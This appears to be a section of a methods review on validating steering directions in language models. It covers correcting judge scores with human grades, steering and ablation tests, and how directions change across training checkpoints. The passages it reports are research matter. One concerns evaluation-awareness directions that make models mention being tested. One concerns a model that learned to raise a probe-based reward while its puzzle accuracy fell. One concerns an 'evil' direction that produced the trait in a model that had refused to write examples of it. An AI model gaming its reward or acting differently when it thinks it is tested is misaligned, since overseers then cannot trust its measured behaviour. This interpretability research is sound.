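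When items have known answers, researchers can check the judge's scores without human graders. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* that their judge may give too much or too little credit for fine detail. Their most specific targets require exact words, such as "hooray", so a text search could count the judge's mistakes on those targets. For reasoning demand, researchers could generate questions with a known number of steps and check whether the scores rise with the number of steps.

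For other items, people need to grade a random sample that covers the whole range of scores, including the middle. If high scores are rare, researchers can sample more of them, as long as they weight the items to compensate. The raters should not see the judge's scores, and they should work from a definition of the property rather than the judge's rules for assigning points.

Researchers also need to decide in advance how to combine the raters' judgments. In one study that Li and colleagues reviewed, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

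The sample should include every kind of item the judge will grade. In another reviewed study, a judge's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.78 on ordinary medical concepts but 0.24 on deliberately altered ones. A judge that works well on benchmark questions may therefore fail on rewritten questions designed to separate reasoning from length or vocabulary.

### Correcting the scores with human grades

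If humans grade a random sample, researchers can calculate the correlation between projection and human grade without using the judge's scores. This estimate is unbiased but imprecise. If the correlation is 0.6 in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71.

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for combining many machine-made scores with a few human ones. The simplest use is estimating an average. Suppose a judge has graded 10,000 questions for reasoning demand, and both the judge and people have graded another 400 drawn at random from the same source.

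1. Average the judge's scores over the 10,000 questions. Say this gives 0.60.
2. On the other 400, subtract the human grade from the judge's score for each question and average the differences. Say the judge is too high by 0.10.
3. Subtract this error from the first average: 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.
4. Calculate the standard error from both sources of uncertainty:

√(variance of judge scores/10,000 + variance of differences/400)

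If the standard deviation is 0.30 for the judge's scores and 0.15 for the differences, the standard error is √(0.09/10,000 + 0.0225/400) = 0.008, and the 95% interval is 0.50 ± 0.016. The 400 human grades alone, with a standard deviation of 0.30, would give ± 0.029. Matching the narrower interval without the judge would take almost 1,400 human grades. The judge's scores alone would give ± 0.006, but the interval would be centered on the wrong value.

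The method doesn't require an accurate judge, because step 2 measures the judge's average error whatever its cause. A worse judge only widens the interval. If the differences vary more than the human grades do, the interval can be wider than it would be without the judge. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) addresses this by multiplying the judge's scores by a weight estimated from the data. A useless judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate uses almost only the human grades.

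The 2023 method also works for the slope of a regression line, which is closely related to the correlation between projection and property. Suppose the projections are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's scores rise by 0.25 per unit of projection across the questions that only the judge graded. In the human-graded sample, the judge's scores rise by 0.24 per unit and the human grades by 0.15, so the judge's scores overstate the slope by 0.09. The corrected slope is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16.

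Dividing a slope by the standard deviation of the scores turns it into an ordinary correlation. If the standard deviation is 0.30 for both the judge's scores and the human grades, the correlation falls from 0.83 to 0.53. The standard deviation of the human grades is also an estimate, so researchers should bootstrap the whole calculation, resampling both sets of questions. They could approximate Spearman's ρ by applying the same steps to ranks, but they would have to rank the human grades against a sample rather than the full set of questions.

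A shared cue such as question length would no longer inflate the correlation, as long as the human raters ignored it. If they also gave longer questions higher grades, the corrected correlation would still include that bias.

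## Further tests: intervening on activations and comparing checkpoints

Human grades can bring the measured correlation closer to the true one, but even an accurately measured correlation would not show that the model uses the direction. Researchers test this by changing the hidden states along the direction while the model runs and checking whether its output changes.

### Adding and removing a direction

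Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* + α*r*

The number α is the steering strength. With the difference in means as *r*, an α of 1 moves a hidden state by the whole gap between the two groups' averages, and a negative α moves it the other way. To remove the feature instead, researchers subtract the part of the hidden state that lies along the unit direction, which sets the projection to zero:

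*h*′ = *h* − (*r̂* · *h*)*r̂*

In the toy example, *r* was (2, 2, 1), and the fifth question had the hidden state (3, 2, 2) and a projection of 4. Adding half of *r* gives (4, 3, 2.5), with a projection of 5.5. Removing the component along *r̂* gives (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), with a projection of 0.

Now suppose the model's later layers respond only to the first number minus the second. That difference is 1 in the original hidden state and stays 1 after either the addition or the removal, so neither change affects the answer. The projection still separates the reasoning questions from the recall questions perfectly, but the model doesn't use it.

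Adding the direction to a model's activations tests whether it can change the output, and removing it tests whether the output depends on it. The results can differ, for example when a model encodes the same information along two directions. Removing one may then have no effect, even though adding either one does.

Removing the direction sets every projection to 0, which may be far from the model's usual values. The toy recall questions had projections of 2 and 2.67, so 0 is unusual for both groups, and a change in the output may only mean that the model handles unusual hidden states badly. A less disruptive test sets every projection to the overall average, which is 3.83 in the example.

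### Steering towards reasoning or recall

Hong and colleagues give both formulas but report results only for addition. They added the direction to all tokens of each question at one layer, with a positive α for the reasoning benchmarks and a negative α for the memory benchmarks. They chose the size of α in steps of 0.05 on validation questions, then measured accuracy on separate test questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after steering in the four base models.

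| Benchmark | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
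| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and fell in none. Tuning makes this result less surprising, because it discards strengths that lower accuracy. If an α of 0 was among the options, a useless direction would mostly have left accuracy unchanged, and a direction that helped slightly for some unrelated reason would have produced small gains across the cases.

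The gains are also uneven, averaging nearly 8 percentage points on each half of MMLU-Pro but only about 1 to 3 points on each of the other benchmarks. If steering improved reasoning in general, one would expect larger gains on GSM8K and MGSM, which consist entirely of multi-step problems.

One possible explanation is that steering helps a base model finish within the 200-token limit, or state its choice in the expected format, without improving how it works out the answer. OLMo2's initial score on the ten-option reasoning questions was 11.3%, barely better than guessing. Reporting how many responses contained a readable answer before and after steering would test this explanation.

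The choice of sign follows from the hypothesis, but the table doesn't include results for the opposite sign. If subtracting the direction also raised accuracy on reasoning questions, the gains would be weak evidence that the direction represents reasoning.

Hong and colleagues partly filled this gap with a second experiment, in which they varied α in both directions for GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic and the memory half of MMLU-Pro. Raising α above zero increased accuracy on both sets of word problems in all four models. Lowering it below zero reduced accuracy on the word problems but improved it on the memory questions. These opposite effects are better evidence than the table, because a general improvement in answer format would not produce them.

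Negative steering lowered performance more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, where an α of −0.05 raised it slightly. This fits the study's hypothesis that the models had memorised some GSM8K problems. But the models may instead have less margin for error on the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic, in which case any disturbance would lower performance more there.

### The 184 contradictory questions

Hong and colleagues also tested whether hidden states on the wrong side of zero cause errors. They selected the 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B-base had answered incorrectly and whose projection contradicted GPT-4o's score. They then steered each question's hidden state towards the side that matched its score. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers.

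The starting accuracy is 0 because of the selection, so no intervention could have lowered it, and changing some of the answers would probably have raised it. Picking at random from the ten options would give an accuracy of about 0.10, or 18 correct answers. The observed accuracy is clearly higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.27.

Random guessing is too low a baseline, however, because the model has some relevant information about many of the questions it fails. Suppose it can only guess on half of the 184 questions, but on the other half a small disturbance would lead it to the right answer 32% of the time. Accuracy after a small disturbance in any direction would then be 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.21.

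Two comparisons would help separate these explanations. The first is to steer the contradictory questions that the model answered correctly, to check whether steering spoils as many answers as it repairs. The second is to steer questions that the model failed even though their projections agreed with GPT-4o's scores. If about a fifth of those also became correct, having a projection on the wrong side of zero would not explain the errors.

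One of the study's two published examples fits its account better than the other. After steering towards memory, LLaMA answered the sound-wave question correctly. The other question asks how fast a 4G network transmits data, and steering changed the answer from 10 Gbps to a range of 100 Mbps to 1 Gbps. The study classifies the first error as overthinking and the second as "shallow memory recall", yet it corrected both by moving the hidden state towards memory. The account is hard to disprove if the same intervention can correct both too much reasoning and too shallow a recall.

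### Comparing with other directions

The March 2025 version of the reasoning-direction study compares each steered model only with the same model left alone. It reports no steering with random directions, which would show how much of each gain comes from disturbing the model and tuning the strength. Such a control needs only a few steps:

1. Draw 20 random directions and scale each to the length of *r*.
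2. For each one, choose the strength on the same validation questions, in the same steps and with the same rules for the sign.
3. Measure accuracy on the same test questions, including the 184.

If the real direction beats all 20, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21.

Random directions are still a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents, so adding it may have little effect on the output. A difference-in-means direction for another property, such as question length or subject, would be a stricter control. If a length direction raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro as much as the reasoning direction did, the gains would not be specific to reasoning.

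### Strong steering from a weak predictor

Heidari and colleagues steered four of their six models along the evaluation-awareness direction, which had barely predicted the judge's scores. They used one response to each of 1,000 MASK prompts. They scaled the direction at each layer to the average length of the model's hidden states, so an α of −1 adds a vector that points towards the evaluation side and is about as long as the hidden state.

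| Model | Average judge score without steering | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.03 | about 1.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 0.07 | about 0.7 |
| Olmo3-32B | 0.06 | about 0.2 |

Results for the fourth model, Qwen3-32B, were irregular, and some combinations of layer and strength produced empty responses. The increases in the table are the highest across all layers and strengths tested, so they are somewhat optimistic.

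Heidari and colleagues take an average above 1 to mean that any prompt can be expected to produce some mention of evaluation. That doesn't follow, because the average would be 1.5 if half of the responses scored 3 and half scored 0.

The study compares its correlations with those of random directions but reports no such comparison for steering. This omission matters less here than it would for accuracy on multiple-choice questions, because a model disturbed by steering can easily pick the right option by chance but is unlikely to start writing about being tested, which is what the judge scores.

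The weak correlation and the strong steering effect are compatible because steering changes the projection by more than it naturally varies between prompts. Suppose a model mentions testing whenever its projection falls below −10, but MASK prompts naturally have projections between −3 and 3. The natural differences then don't affect whether the model mentions testing, so ρ is about zero. Steering by −15 moves every prompt below −10, and every response mentions testing.

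The remarks that models make without steering may also have another cause. Many of the sampled responses with a score of 1 contained speculation that the user was testing the model's consistency, for example after a reporter in a role-play asked it to confirm a denial. But the direction comes from pairs of prompts that contrast a real user with an AI evaluator. It could represent formal evaluation well and still be of little use for predicting which prompts lead to speculation about a persistent reporter.

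Steering may also introduce a topic. Adding the difference in activations between "evaluator" prompts and "user" prompts may make a model write about evaluators, much as a direction for food might make it write about food. This would show that the direction can produce remarks about evaluators, but not that it produces the ones models make without steering.

Steering towards ordinary use is more informative, because it should suppress the natural remarks if the direction causes them. It did not consistently lower the scores. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to baselines that were already close to zero. Low baselines do limit the test, but Olmo3-7B made such remarks on 65 of the 1,000 prompts without steering, enough to detect a fall by half. The lack of a consistent reduction is therefore weak evidence that the direction doesn't cause the remarks. Removing the direction would be a useful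 further check, since it doesn't require choosing a steering strength.

### A strong predictor with no steering effect

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student course project, studied a 0.5-billion-parameter model that solves Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. A probe trained on the hidden state at the end of the model's written reasoning predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.98.

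They then steered along the probe's direction at the same point in 97 attempts and compared the results with those from steering along a random direction. Without steering, accuracy was 57.7%.

| Strength | Accuracy, probe direction | Accuracy, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
| 2.0 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the direction predicts correctness but does not control it. They needed the random direction to reach this conclusion, because it raised accuracy by 6 points at a strength of 0.5. The same gain from the direction of interest would have looked like a modest success.

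With 97 attempts, however, the difference between two accuracies has a margin of error of about 14 points, assuming the runs are independent. Most of LLaMA's gains in the reasoning-direction study would be too small to detect in a test this size.

The choice of direction may matter too. A probe's weights can point well away from the difference in means, and intervening along the difference in means might have had more effect.

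Accuracy is also hard to improve by strengthening this feature. By the end of its reasoning, the model has usually either found a working equation or failed to, and strengthening a signal that means "this is correct" can't supply a missing equation. The model might still use the signal to decide whether to stop or try again. Measuring how often it revises its answer would test that use more directly.

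A steering effect can also be small because the behaviour is already near its maximum. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built directions for 53 traits in two models and had a language model score the steered responses from 0 to 100. Nine of the traits concerned carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented. All nine scored at least 70 without steering, and steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. In Qwen3-8B, steering raised 19 general traits, including sarcasm and sycophancy, by an average of 21.4 points. For a trait near the top of the scale, subtracting the direction is a better test than adding it.

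### Directions before and after further training

Every test so far applies to one checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training. Further training changes the model's weights, so the same question produces different hidden states.

Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public checkpoint that someone else had trained further on GSM8K. The training used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each problem and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. Nabi computed the reasoning direction in each checkpoint from the same 400 questions. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.453 over the 28 layers, with a minimum of 0.173. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same average, 0.445.

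The hidden states also changed between the two checkpoints. A question's hidden states in the two checkpoints had an average cosine of 0.99 at the first layer but only 0.49 at the last. Each checkpoint's own direction or probe still separated reasoning from recall with an AUROC of about 1.

The two results don't conflict, because the direction found after training is computed from the new hidden states. Suppose reasoning questions have the hidden state (4, 0) before training and (0, 4) after it, while recall questions stay at (0, 0). The old direction is (1, 0) and the new one is (0, 1). Each separates the groups perfectly in its own checkpoint, although the cosine between them is 0. In the new checkpoint, the old direction gives every question a projection of 0, so it can't separate the groups.

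Nabi's directions overlap more than that, and the cosine alone doesn't determine how well the old direction would work. The gap between the new group averages, measured along the old direction, is

*r̂*(old) · *r*(new) = cos × ‖*r*(new)‖

so a cosine of 0.453 leaves 45% of the gap. Suppose the groups are six standard deviations apart along the new direction and follow normal distributions. If each group's spread is the same along the old direction, the groups are still 2.7 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.97. If the spread is twice as large, it is 0.83. With a cosine of 0.173 and the same spread, it is 0.77.

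Nabi did not test the old direction on the new checkpoint, so we don't know which of these cases applies. This matters for DiRL, a training method that Nabi discusses, because it extracts a reasoning direction once and keeps it fixed throughout reinforcement learning. Nabi does not claim that DiRL fails, since a direction could be useful early in training even if it later goes out of date.

A low cosine may also partly reflect noise in the two directions. Computing the direction twice in one checkpoint, from separate halves of the questions, would show how far noise alone lowers the cosine below 1. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the difference here, because the hidden states for identical questions changed so much. But the comparison uses only one small model and one outside checkpoint, so it can't show which part of the training changed the direction or whether larger models behave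 similarly.

### A more stable case

Further training doesn't always rotate a direction this much. Heidari and colleagues computed their evaluation-awareness direction at four stages of Olmo3's training: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning on example responses, the model after training on preferences between responses, and the final reasoning model.

| Comparison | Cosine | Angle |
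|---|---|---|
| Reasoning direction, before and after GRPO (average over layers) | 0.453 | 63° |
| Evaluation awareness, Olmo3-7B, base and later stages | 0.72 | 44° |
| Evaluation awareness, Olmo3-32B, base and later stages | 0.83 | 34° |
| Evaluation awareness, between the later stages of either model | at least 0.998 | at most 4° |

The direction changed substantially between the base model and the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, and hardly at all after that. The Olmo3 figures come from each model's single best layer, whereas Nabi's average includes middle layers where the change was greatest. The properties and training methods also differ, so the table doesn't show that one property has a more stable direction than the other.

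Hong and colleagues suggest that the reasoning feature arises during pretraining, based on similar layer profiles in the base and instruction-tuned models. Each profile compares each question's hidden state with a direction from the same model, so the profiles could stay similar even if the direction had rotated between models. The cosine between the base and instruction-tuned directions would test the suggestion more directly.

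### Repeating the tests on a new checkpoint

The simplest way to test whether a validation carries over to a new checkpoint is to project its hidden states onto the old direction and recompute ρ and the AUROC. Yeung and Ramaswamy ran this kind of test with their correctness probes on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. A probe trained on either checkpoint had an AUROC of at least 0.95 on the other, as long as they read the hidden state at the same point in the text.

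A steering direction built in one model can also work in a related one. Zeng and colleagues could not build a direction for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples, so they built one in a fine-tuned variant that did write them. Adding this direction to the original model produced the trait, although the model's written reasoning still contained some refusals.

A direction's effect on behaviour can change between checkpoints even when the direction itself barely does. In Olmo3-32B, steering had its largest effect in the base model. The effect was smaller after fine-tuning and preference training, then partly recovered in the final version, although the direction was almost identical at these last three stages. The study's abstract claim that steering effects grow at every stage applies only to the 7-billion-parameter model. A high cosine similarity between the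 directions at two checkpoints is therefore not a reason to skip the steering test on the new one.

Using a direction as a training reward may change how steering along it affects the model. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used their probe's output as the reward for further reinforcement learning, the model learned to raise the probe's score, but its accuracy on the puzzles fell by 25 percentage points. After this training, steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by 8 points more than steering along a random direction, compared with 2 points before. Steering along a nearly perpendicular direction that also predicted correctness still had no effect. If this test also used about 100 attempts, 8 points is within the margin of error, and a larger sample would be needed to confirm the change.
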